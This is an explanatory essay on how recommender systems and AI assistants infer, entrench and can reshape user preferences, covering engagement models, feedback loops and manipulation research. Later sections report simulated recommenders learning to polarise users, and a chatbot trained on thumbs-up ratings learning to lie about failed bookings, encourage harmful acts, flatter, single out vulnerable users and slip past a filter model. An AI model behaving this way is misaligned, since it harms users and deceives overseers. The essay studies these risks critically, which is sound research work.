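Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. A system should probably ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that reflects what matters to the person, but Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone which had happened. They suggest asking people for their reasons as well.

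The instability also limits what a model can learn. Prediction errors were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group of participants than for the most stable, depending on the model. For the least stable group, errors generally grew as more time passed after training. Participants chose between two options, much as people did with the lotteries, so some of the 26% of choices that Claude failed to predict from people's earlier ones may be ones that the same people would have made differently on another day.

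### When each source is the better guide

Asking people what they want is most clearly useful when they face temptation. The people choosing between lotteries had little temptation to resist, and their choices predicted them slightly better than their words did. In the experiment with news articles, people enjoyed their reading more when the recommendations followed their actual preferences, but were less likely to think their time was well spent. The timing of the question also matters. A woman who gives in to the smell of the fryer at noon will probably give better evidence of what she wants for lunch if the canteen asks her the evening before.

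Behaviour is stronger evidence of what people want when they can see how their choices turn out and then choose again. A commuter who has tried both trains and has taken the slower one for a year probably has a reason, even if she can't explain it. Someone who picked a pension fund at 25 and never looked at it again has revealed very little about what they want. Feeds fall in between, because users enjoy a post at once but any regret comes later, when they may have closed the app. Asking people after they have read something, as Khambatta and colleagues did, captures some of what is missing from click data. RLHF ratings also miss later consequences, because raters usually judge an answer before anyone has acted on it.

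Some wants are easy to put into words. A diner can state a nut allergy in one sentence, while a program that only watched her eat would need many meals to notice it, and might still mistake it for a dislike. Attitudes to risk are harder to state, because most people have never had to describe theirs. A system can instead ask people to make choices. Two well-chosen lotteries were as informative as a written prompt that people had to spend at least a minute on. This works only if the designer knows which choices are revealing, and nobody has a comparable set of test questions for what someone wants from a holiday or a news feed.

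An assistant that has both a user's history and an instruction needs a way to handle conflicts between them. Ellis and Huang gave a single agent both kinds of information and looked at the cases where they pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 49%. Which source should take priority is a moral question as well as a technical one, but a user who switches from one model to the other will change how often instructions override history, probably without knowing.

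People also sometimes have a reason to misreport what they want. A shopper has one if a seller's chatbot asks for the most she would pay. The lottery players' bonuses could depend on how well the agent chose for them, so misleading instructions might have cost them money. Someone who tells a researcher that they want more fact-checking in their feed loses nothing if that isn't true.

People's actions seem more trustworthy than their answers because actions have consequences, but less so once people know that a system is learning from them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found that users change their behaviour to influence what an algorithm will show them later. Their clicks then depend not only on their interests but also on how they think the algorithm works and how far ahead they are looking. One participant in the study by Kim and colleagues had liked a single conspiracy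 post and was then shown many similar ones. After an experience like that, a user may scroll past a video she would have enjoyed to avoid being shown fifty more, and the feed will record that she wasn't interested.

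## How does serving inferred preferences entrench mistakes?

A feed that wrongly records a user's lack of interest in a topic will show fewer posts about it, and so collect less evidence that could correct the error. The opposite error, mistaking something a person finds hard to resist for something they want, can last just as long, because the person will often respond to what the system serves and each response looks like confirmation. Both errors can occur without bad intentions by the company running the system.

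### Two selves and one feed

A party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. Her host might conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, even though she hopes he will take it away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of a platform that wants to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay.

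In the model, each reader has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the reader moves on to the next one without deciding to. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self benefits from the posts up to a point, after which every further post wastes time. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's wants as the reader's actual preferences. This is a normative assumption, since both selves produce the reader's behaviour.

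They derive two averages:

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is the value of a post while she is still interested, and W is what the same time would be worth to her elsewhere. After each post, q is the probability that she is still interested, and p is the probability that her impulsive self makes her continue to the next one. The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that she wants, and the second covers the part after she has had enough. If she expects the benefit to be negative, she doesn't open the app.

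Suppose v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so she wants five posts per visit on average. The table shows what happens as the company makes its posts harder to put down.

| Chance that impulse carries her on (p) | Posts per visit | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The company sees only the middle column, so its experiments appear to succeed until she abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the value of p that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit.

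Longer visits can also be a good sign. If the company had instead made its posts interesting for longer, raising q to about 0.89 and keeping p at 0, she would also have read nine posts per visit, but with a benefit of 18 instead of 6. The company cannot tell from the length of her visits which change it has made.

More gripping posts are sometimes also better. If v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises, her benefit increases to a peak of about 11.5 when p is 0.55, then declines. Visits can also lengthen for reasons unrelated to impulse, as when a website offers a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement is a good guide to benefit if no content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable. These conditions may hold for a recipe site, but they seem less likely to hold for a feed that mixes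 family news with celebrity feuds.

They suggest that companies survey people after visits of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to leave. The model contains no data on real users and assumes the reader can predict how much she will benefit from a visit on average. Someone who keeps underestimating how long she'll stay would keep visiting even though the visits leave her worse off.

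### A recommender that learns which tricks work

Gorman and Armstrong simulated what happens when a recommender knows more about its users. Each day it picks one of 1,000 randomly generated videos and tries to get a user to watch it to the end. Each video has five numbers for features that people may like, such as genre and storyline, and five for tricks that hold attention, such as cliffhangers. The user has ten matching numbers, five for her tastes and five for her susceptibility to the tricks.

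chance of finishing the video = exp(−d_R² − d_p²)

benefit to the user = 10 − 100 d_R²

d_R is the distance between the video and her preferences, and d_p is the distance between its tricks and her weaknesses. A benefit of zero means watching the video is worth as much to her as whatever she would have done instead. The following two videos show how the formulas can conflict.

| | d_R² | d_p² | Chance of finishing | Benefit if watched |
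|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.05 | 0.90 | 39% | 5 |
| Video B | 0.30 | 0.05 | 70% | −20 |

A user could be shown either of two videos. Video A suits her but has little to keep her watching, while video B doesn't suit her but uses tricks that do keep her watching. A recommender that maximises finished videos chooses B.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 simulated users. When a recommender knew users' preferences and weaknesses and maximised finished videos, users watched its choice about 77% of the time and ended up at about −2.4. When a recommender always chose the video closest to their preferences, users watched it only 46% of the time but ended up at about +3.

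Another recommender started with information only about users' preferences, and it also chose videos to maximise how many were finished. At first it harmed users less than the other engagement maximisers did. As it learned from users' viewing which tricks got them to finish videos, its predictions improved but its choices became worse for them.

Several of these results follow from the model's assumptions. Preferences and weaknesses have equal weight in the first formula, so knowing either is equally useful for predicting what people finish, as Gorman and Armstrong point out. Benefit depends only on d_R, so the recommender that minimises d_R must do best per video watched. The model gives the tricks no value of their own, although a cliffhanger can be part of a good story. Whether the engagement maximiser's benefit is negative depends on a chosen constant. If the benefit formula had started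 from 20 instead of 10, the engagement maximiser would have left users better off than doing something else, though still with worse videos than they could have had.

The simulated user also comes back every day, however bad yesterday's video was. Kleinberg's reader would eventually stop coming back, so a company that wants to keep its customers has some reason to avoid showing video B. The simulation therefore illustrates how a weakness can look like a preference, but its figures aren't estimates of the harm real recommenders do.

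Some field evidence suggests that engagement doesn't always reflect what people want. Gorman and Armstrong cite a 2018 experiment by Qian Zhao and colleagues, who found what they called "negative engagement", clicks people made because they had trouble finding what they wanted. A system that maximised clicks would make it harder for them to find it. The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues likewise found that the ranking selected political posts that readers wanted less.

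### How a record can confirm itself

A system that interprets clicks correctly can still entrench an error, because it also determines what people can click on. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop in which people's behaviour becomes data, a model learns from it, and the model's recommendations shape what people do next.

Suppose a reader likes gardening and cycling equally and clicks on about 10% of the posts she sees on each topic. On the first day, her feed shows 50 posts on each. By chance, she clicks on six about gardening and four about cycling.

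If the feed divides the next day's posts in proportion to her clicks, she will see 60 about gardening and 40 about cycling. On average, she will again click on six gardening posts and four cycling posts, which appears to confirm the split. Her accidental preference for gardening will persist unless another accident reverses it.

Most feeds favour the leading candidate more strongly than that. If this one divides posts in proportion to the square of the clicks, gardening gets 36/(36 + 16), or 69%, on the second day. If her clicks then match their expected numbers, it gets 84% on the third day and 96% on the fourth. Her taste has not changed, but from the record she now appears to care about almost nothing except gardening.

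The feed could correct for this by dividing her clicks by the number of posts it showed her. By the fourth day, however, only about four of her 100 posts are about cycling, and she will probably click on none of them, so the feed collects almost none of the evidence it needs for the correction. Chen and colleagues therefore list collecting some data at random as one way to break the loop, though this means showing her some posts that the system predicts she will dislike.

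Popularity bias comes from the same arithmetic applied to a whole population. A film that many people have watched appears in more recommendations, so more people watch it. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, an algorithm recommended films, simulated viewers accepted some of them, and the new ratings joined the data for the next round. With all three algorithms tested, the recommended films became more popular on average and people's recorded tastes moved away from where they started.

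Men had supplied about three quarters of the ratings. Over the 20 rounds, women's recorded tastes shifted further than men's and came to resemble those of the original, mostly male population. Mansoury and colleagues stress that what the women actually liked had not changed. Later recommendations based on the record would therefore suit them less well.

The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because its viewers chose films by their position in the list rather than by taste. A real viewer who dislikes war films can ignore them even at the top of the list, and the system may learn from that. But people can respond to poor recommendations by using the service less. De Pasquale and colleagues describe how groups for whom a model is less accurate get less relevant items and engage less, which reinforces the gap in quality.

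The loop also affects what there is to recommend. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, creators whose work gets early engagement are more likely to be promoted, and creators shift towards formats known to attract it. If cycling videos lose their audience, their creators may switch to gardening. Our reader would then find little about cycling even if the feed corrected its record.

### When exposure changes the taste itself

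In the gardening example, the reader's interests stay the same and only the record changes. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) consider what happens if exposure also changes her interests. They assume that people come to like a kind of item slightly more after seeing one that suits them and slightly less after seeing one that doesn't, an effect they call drift.

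Their recommender gives each item a score s by matrix factorisation, the method behind many Netflix Prize entries. It converts the score into a predicted chance that she will like the item. For items with a positive score, the true chance is higher:

true chance − predicted chance = γ × (1 − predicted chance) × r(s)

The number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, measures how easily exposure influences her. The function r(s) = 2.33 × s × exp(−s²) is largest for mild preferences and shrinks for strong ones, on the assumption that people with firm opinions have little room left to change.

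Suppose γ = 0.5 and a video about restoring old knives has a score of 0.5. The system predicts a 62% chance that she will like it, but the true chance is 79%. Her reactions show that the prediction was too low, so the system raises the score. At a score of 1, it predicts 73%, and the true chance is 85%. At a score of 2, the figures are 88% and 89%. As the score rises, the prediction gets closer to the true chance but never reaches it.

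Kalimeris and colleagues prove that a system's estimate of a user's preferences becomes more extreme at every step if the items are varied enough and the system starts with any information about the user. In their simulations, which included real film and song ratings, the chance of liking each item moved towards either 0 or 1. The recommendations concentrated on items similar to those the user liked according to the system's initial estimate.

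In a simulation, even when a kind of content made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, its share of an interested user's recommendations kept growing. Ordinary items that resembled it led the user to it. On a real platform, these items might be borderline videos that lead a curious viewer to more objectionable ones.

The proof assumes that people drift in this way and does not establish that they do. Kalimeris and colleagues chose the drift function because it seemed plausible and resembled ones used in models of political opinion. They did not measure it in viewers. In their simulations, the effects were much weaker for people who were less easily influenced. The recommender in this model is also not designed to change anyone, and a system that gains by changing its users raises a separate problem.

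### What happens with real users

The same team ran a trial on Facebook's video recommender. They selected people for whom more than 25% of the videos recommended over a week probably contained borderline nudity. Facebook allowed this content but considered it potentially objectionable. For about 37,000 of these people, the team multiplied the score of such videos by 0.1. A control group of the same size kept the usual ranking.

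Over three weeks, the first group saw less and less of this content compared with the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions increased by up to 2% overall. Interaction would more likely have fallen if the old ranking had been giving people what they wanted, so the trial is good evidence that the ranking had shown people too much content matching an apparent interest. It does not establish that a feedback loop was the cause, since a single bad estimate could have had the same effect, and the team did not report whether anyone's tastes had changed.

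Other evidence suggests that recommenders push people towards extreme content less than many critics feared. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) describe conflicting findings from two kinds of study. Automated accounts that blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content. But studies of real people's browsing suggest that people mostly reach such content in other ways, such as through links on other websites.

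The difference may come from whether a person or an automated account does the clicking. In a simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, the recommender suggests items that similar users have consumed, and each user picks from the suggestions according to her own preferences. Extreme topics appeal strongly to a few people and hardly at all to the rest, so most users pass over an extreme video when they have an alternative, and the recommender can learn to show it less. An automated account that accepts every suggestion doesn't provide this feedback.

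This explanation works for someone who wouldn't enjoy the extreme video. It is less reassuring about the few who would, who are the people Kalimeris and colleagues had in mind. An average over all users could show no increase in extreme content while a small group saw far more of it.

How much sensitive content users see also depends on the algorithm. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared the share of 100 recommendations that carried a content warning, such as one for gore, with the share in the user's own history. Among films, recommending the most popular ones increased exposure the most. A matrix-factorisation method recommended a smaller share of items with warnings than users had chosen themselves. In a second dataset, of fan fiction, random recommendations increased exposure the most, so personalising them protected users from some of this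 content.

These results are consistent with the proof about matrix factorisation, because they measure one batch of recommendations rather than the effect of hundreds of rounds of feedback. They show that recommendations need not narrow at the start. Whether they narrow later depends on how readily people reject bad suggestions and whether they are offered any other kind.

### Can users correct the system?

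A person who notices that a system has misjudged her can try to teach it. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes what this would require. In one example, a woman opens a music service at work to listen to something calm, but she also loves a singer whose songs distract her. She decides on reflection whether to accept a recommendation, but how long she then listens depends on impulse.

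The service is designed to maximise listening time, and it hasn't identified what kind of user she is. Some people find the singer both more gripping and more rewarding than the calm music. To stop the service recommending him, she has to turn him down often enough that he brings in no more listening time than the calm music. If she listens to him for 40 minutes each time she accepts, and to calm music for ten, she must accept him less than a quarter of the time.

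Each refusal costs her something, because she does enjoy the singer. Suppose that accepting calm music is worth 10 points to her and accepting the singer is worth 8. If she accepts the singer five times in a row, she gets 40 points. If she refuses him once and the service then offers calm music four times, she also gets 40. Refusing is worthwhile only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead. Shirali's general condition is that her horizon must be longer than

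r_b / (r_b − r_a)

where r_b is the value of the content she would rather have and r_a is the value of the tempting content. If the singer were worth 9 points, the threshold would be ten recommendations. She would also lose less by giving in, but the loss would recur with each recommendation.

This condition applies when other people's behaviour makes the singer the default. If enough users share her aim, the service offers calm music from the start and she doesn't have to give up anything. The burden falls on people whose wants are unusual for the service they use. The loop in the film simulation similarly distorted the minority's record more than the majority's.

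Shirali then adds a button that lets the user signal disinterest by giving up a fraction of a point. She no longer has to refuse the singer completely, because pressing the button conveys some of what a refusal would. If she loses half a point by pressing it, the threshold falls from 5 recommendations to 4.25. If she would listen to the singer for only 20 minutes, it falls to 3.25. The button therefore helps least when the tempting content is most gripping. Feeds already offer similar controls, but few people use them.

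The real burden is probably heavier than these numbers. Shirali assumes that the algorithm fully understands how each kind of user behaves, so it can learn what she wants from a single refusal. Real systems have to allow for skips that mean nothing. If this service needed ten refusals before it responded, she would break even after 50 recommendations instead of five.

Her refusals could also mislead the service about what she wants at other times. Shirali treats each session separately, with one fixed aim, and notes that the same woman might happily listen to the singer when she is relaxing. If the service applies what it learned during the day to the evening, it will withhold music that she wants.

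The model also assumes that users know how much each kind of content is worth to them, which is often the hardest part. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot whose emotionally validating replies keep a client talking but delay her progress. To steer it, she would have to leave conversations that comfort her, and she might not realise for weeks which ones had helped.

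## Can a system learn to manipulate the people it learns from?

Repeated exposure can change what a person likes even when the change doesn't increase the feed's reward. The problem is worse when it does, because a system rewarded for satisfying people's preferences can increase its reward by making those preferences easier to satisfy.

Suppose a news app earns 0.5 points a day by giving a reader the local news she likes. It could instead steer her towards rumours about football transfers, which never run out. The rumours bore her at first, so the app earns only 0.2 points a day for five days. Once she is hooked, it earns 0.9 points a day.

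| Days the app plans for | Total if it serves her as she is | Total if it steers her |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 23.5 |

An app that plans up to eight days ahead does best by leaving the user's tastes alone, while one that plans further ahead does best by changing them. Nobody at the company has to intend this. Reinforcement learning favours whichever recommendations bring the highest total reward, and that total can rise either because the app serves the user better or because the user's tastes have become easier to satisfy.

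Football rumours are only one way this can happen. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, point out that a platform may have more content for some tastes than for others, and that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. They also describe a growing trend towards training recommenders on long-term engagement instead of the next click.

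### What simulated recommenders learned

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) distinguishes between having an opportunity to change a user and exploiting it. The opportunity exists if recommendations can affect a user's opinions and the new opinions can lead to more clicks. A recommender exploits the opportunity if it makes any recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations had no effect on people's preferences. Researchers can't run that comparison on real users, so they rely on simulations.

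In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a program recommends 30 political posts to a user, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. One of the five simulated users starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Posts from the opposing side make users more likely to click on posts from their own, up to a limit of 75%. They based this effect on studies in which people became more polarised after seeing a lot of opposing content, but simplified it heavily.

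With the left-wing user, the program spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying which side he was on. In the second quarter it showed him mostly right-wing posts, which he rarely clicked on but which hardened his views. It then took advantage of this by returning to left-wing posts. It exploited every user except the centrist. The arithmetic is similar to the news app's. Thirty left-wing posts at 40% would bring 12 clicks from the left-wing user. If ten right-wing posts were enough to harden his views as far as they would go, they would bring one click and the remaining 20 posts would bring 15, for a total of 16.

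The researchers chose a simple learning method that is guaranteed to find the best policy eventually, so the result shows that polarising people was the best policy in this small world. It does not show whether a commercial system would discover such a policy among millions of posts.

In the 2022 study, Carroll and colleagues compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained for long-term engagement. They also trained a third, which lost points if its choices would have suited users badly under either of two other sets of preferences: those the users started with, and those they would have developed from random recommendations, a stand-in for having no recommender. The table gives the total engagement value of each recommender's choices, judged by each set of preferences.

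| Preferences used to judge the choices | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those users have at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those they started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have developed with random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only engagement (the first row) would choose the long-term recommender, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender also shifted people's preferences, though less. The penalty prevented most of the damage but reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, which a company competing for users might not accept.

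Carroll's team designed the simulation so that manipulating users would increase the system's reward. Users chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, which let the system earn more reward from them, and all users started with preferences some way from those that yielded the most. The team acknowledges that not all real settings have this property.

Field evidence supports parts of this account. People's reactions to ranked feeds show that engagement can reward content they say they don't want, and Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms such as Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning. But Carroll's team wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much systems manipulate people's preferences in practice. Neither the trial on Facebook's video recommender nor the experiment on Facebook and Instagram provides that measurement. To show that a live system had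 learned to shift preferences, researchers would need to measure what people want before and after using it, compare them with people the system didn't serve, and establish that its training rewarded the change.

### Which self should the system serve?

Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order a burger. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) then suppose that training rewarded the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction, and that it learned that soothing her worries about her health worked better than encouraging her to eat vegetables. She ends up content with her burgers, but this outcome would have horrified her when she first asked for help.

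The standard model has one fixed reward function. Carroll's 2024 paper replaces it with a family of them, R_θ, where θ (theta) is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. What the system does can change θ, so the designer has to decide which θ judges each step. Leaving out the state of the world to keep the notation short, two of the options are

real-time total = R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + R_θ₂(a₂) + …

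initial total = R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₀(a₁) + R_θ₀(a₂) + …

where aₜ is the system's action at step t and θₜ is her state of mind at that step. In the first sum, each action answers to the person she is at the time. In the second, they all answer to the person she was at the start.

The paper's main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to see them all the time if he came to believe them. The first theory he sees scores −100, because he doesn't believe in them yet, and each later one scores +100. By the third step, a system that maximises the real-time total, which uses Bob's preferences at each step, has gained by converting him. A system that maximises the total according to his initial preferences would leave him alone. But if he already believed the theories when training began, that system would keep him believing them, and would draw him back in if he stopped.

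Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives.

| Whose judgement counts | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system can gain by changing her |
| The person she becomes | Nothing she wanted earlier protects her from influence |
| The person she was at the start | The system holds her to old views, or pursues an old goal that makes her miserable |
| The people she would have become without the system | It cannot help her improve on that course, and may still influence her |
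| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how she would have changed | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One version of her that the designer considers right | Somebody has to pick the version |
| Every version of her, all of whom must be at least as well served as if the system did nothing | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

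An example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows how the third objective can fail. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though being one won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition gets him writing, and he finds that he hates the life. The assistant keeps pushing him because it goes by the judgement he made before he knew what that life was like.

The paper also proves a general version of the news-app result. It applies when a person has two possible sets of preferences, the system can permanently change one to the other, and the outcomes of the system's actions are certain. If the best long-run average score under the real-time objective is higher after the change than without it, every best plan over a long enough period includes the change. The initial loss affects only how long the period must be. If our reader stayed bored for 100 days instead of five,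 an app that planned 176 days ahead would still do better by steering her.

### Teachers change preferences too

Education, therapy and honest argument change what people want, and few would call them manipulation. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that influence may be the main reason to build a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot. A system that never changed anyone's preferences could not introduce a teenager to jazz or help a client stop wanting to avoid other people.

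They also note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence on Bob look desirable. In this version, the system gives him piano lessons, which he hates at first but would later love. The first lesson scores −100 and later ones score +100, as the conspiracy theories did. A formula that uses only these scores can't distinguish the two cases, so telling teaching from manipulation requires other information.

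The difference is partly in the method. A pupil usually knows that the teacher is trying to change her, can ask for reasons and can stop attending. The left-wing user in the simulation didn't know why he was seeing right-wing posts, and the posts worked by provoking him, whether or not they contained a good argument. But method doesn't settle every case, because advertisers are often open about wanting to change people's tastes, and a child doesn't choose her school. The objection shows that a blanket ban on preference shift would be wrong, but it doesn't justify letting a system pick whichever shift brings in the most engagement.

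### What a chatbot learned from thumbs-up ratings

A chatbot can influence its own ratings within a single conversation, because users rate an answer after reading it. In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). The model talked to simulated users played by other language models, training made its well-rated answers more likely and its badly rated ones less likely, and the process repeated.

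The experiment covered four kinds of conversation.

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and liked answers that supported them. The chatbot learned to encourage them.
- **Booking.** The booking tool failed, and users disliked hearing about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked, to talk users out of the trip, or to carry on as if it had never tried to book.
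- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** Users liked agreement, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with even extreme views.

The model had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of these conversations, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), more than three times as many as the Llama model.

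Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users reward good advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and treated the others properly. In the main version, these descriptions implied that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint. Such targeting is easy to miss, because an auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

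The team tried two safeguards. One was to mix examples from public safety datasets into the training data. Even at 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but they improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. A developer who relied on those tests might have concluded that the model was safe.

The other safeguard used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the bad behaviour. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about tickets and instead nudged users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognising. In the therapy and politics tasks, the filter caught most of the harmful answers, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

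The simulated users rewarded bad behaviour because the researchers designed them to. The experiment is good evidence that a system will learn to find and exploit such a weakness if some users have it, but it doesn't show how many real users do. Williams and colleagues call the feedback in the advice task unrealistic. In most of the training, the system also exploited wishes and blind spots that users already had, so the results are more informative about manipulation and deception in general than about lasting preference shift.

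The team did not test real users, because repeatedly releasing the models to the public would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They point instead to a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which real people judged answers with less at stake. Training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right. The judges were outside evaluators, and a model normally knows nothing about such people, so it can only learn tricks that work on people in general. A chatbot that remembers its users could also learn what works on each of them. Flattery, the milder form of the problem, has already appeared in real products, and OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.

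### Penalties, shorter plans and content limits

The penalty that Carroll's team tested in 2022 requires a forecast of how each recommender would change people. They trained a model to make this forecast from records of what simulated users had seen and chosen. The model still rated penalised recommenders above unpenalised ones, but it overestimated the worst ones. Summed over the three sets of preferences in the table, one unpenalised recommender scored 7.17 by the forecast but 3.36 by the users' true preferences.

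The comparison with random recommendations is also questionable. Someone who sees random videos for a month may lose interest in video, or develop a taste she would never have developed otherwise. The team accepts that its list of safe changes is incomplete, and that the penalty will therefore apply to some harmless changes.

Shortening the period over which a system plans removes the news app's incentive to steer its reader, but it can encourage other kinds of influence. In another example from Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, clickbait earns more today but makes users distrust the service tomorrow. A system that looks one step ahead always chooses clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it. According to the paper, this problem was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. The chatbot experiment shows the limits of short horizons even more clearly, since its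 conversations lasted only one or two turns.

Banning harmful items from a feed doesn't fully solve the problem either. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a platform that never recommends anything harmful. Its users can still turn down the recommendations and find harmful material elsewhere, so

chance of harm = (1 − chance of clicking a recommendation) × harmful share of what attracts the user elsewhere

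Suppose a woman interested in fitness clicks on recommended recipe videos 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time she looks elsewhere, where 5% of what attracts her promotes starvation diets. The chance of harm is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%. If recommending videos about extreme but permitted diets raises her click rate to 70%, the chance seems to fall to 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.5%. But if watching those videos doubles the share of starvation diets in what attracts her elsewhere to 10%, the chance rises to 0.3 × 0.1, or 3%.

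Chee and colleagues prove that if a platform treats a user's tastes as fixed, the recommendations with the most clicks also minimise harm. A penalty for harm, however large, would then change nothing, and engineers might believe they had dealt with the problem. When the team's algorithms allowed for tastes moving towards whatever people choose, they did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm. The test used real film data, but the researchers supplied the rule for how tastes change.

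### Asking people how they want to change

*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, by Ashton and Franklin (2022), objects that penalizing a system for shifting people's preferences ignores whether they welcome the change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wishing not to want cigarettes. One of the paper's two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that protected his current tastes would keep him from coming to like them.

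People also care about how their preferences change. Someone may be glad to grow fond of opera by learning about it, but resent finding out that a company had arranged this to sell tickets. Ashton and Franklin treat manipulation as an outside party deliberately changing a person's preferences without permission, which can happen even if the person knows about it. The word "deliberate" is awkward here because the news app can steer its reader without anyone planning it. Permission is the more useful test for software, though EU law already prohibits some manipulation even if the user has agreed to it.

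They suggest asking people for consent before showing them content likely to change them, much as film classifications warn viewers about what they will see. A service could also show users what it has inferred. For example, a user told that she seems to like 1970s musicals could say whether this is a real taste or the result of one unusual weekend of viewing.

Ashton and Franklin proposed this but did not test it. It requires forecasting how each item will affect a particular person and asking users more questions. Once the news app's reader is hooked on transfer rumours, she may say she is happy with her new interest, even though she might have refused it if the app had asked her first. But letting people veto every change in advance could also block worthwhile ones, such as a student's discovery of philosophy.

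A system could also change the meta-preferences themselves and then obtain genuine consent, as Ashton and Franklin acknowledge. They argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A new burger bar may change what someone wants for lunch without affecting her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness may change that wish too. Stability makes manipulation harder, but the result about long planning periods suggests that a system that plans far enough ahead may still benefit from it. Consulting meta-preferences therefore works better if the system's reward doesn't depend on the answer.

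### Can serving a person's intent wear it away?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, extend the worry from tastes to intentions. Many researchers hope to make AI safe by having it do what people intend. They argue that intentions come partly from a person's surroundings, which increasingly include AI. For a very capable system that aims to satisfy people's intentions, simplifying what they want may be easier than solving their harder problems. People might not notice, because they can feel in control when they are not.

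The paper defines agency as having several worthwhile goals to choose from and the ability to achieve them. It gives each goal a value for the person's long-term well-being, and proposes that an AI system should maximise expected human approval plus a separate agency score. This score is the sum of all the goals' values after the action, with any value that has fallen multiplied by a penalty factor.

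Suppose a woman could become a nurse, open a café or go back to university, and each goal is worth 3 points. An assistant's plan would raise nursing to 8 and cut the other two to 1 each. The sum rises from 9 to 10, so by that measure the plan is an improvement. If the goals that lose value are multiplied by a penalty factor of 0.25, the plan scores 8 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 8.5, which is less than 9, so keeping all three options open is better.

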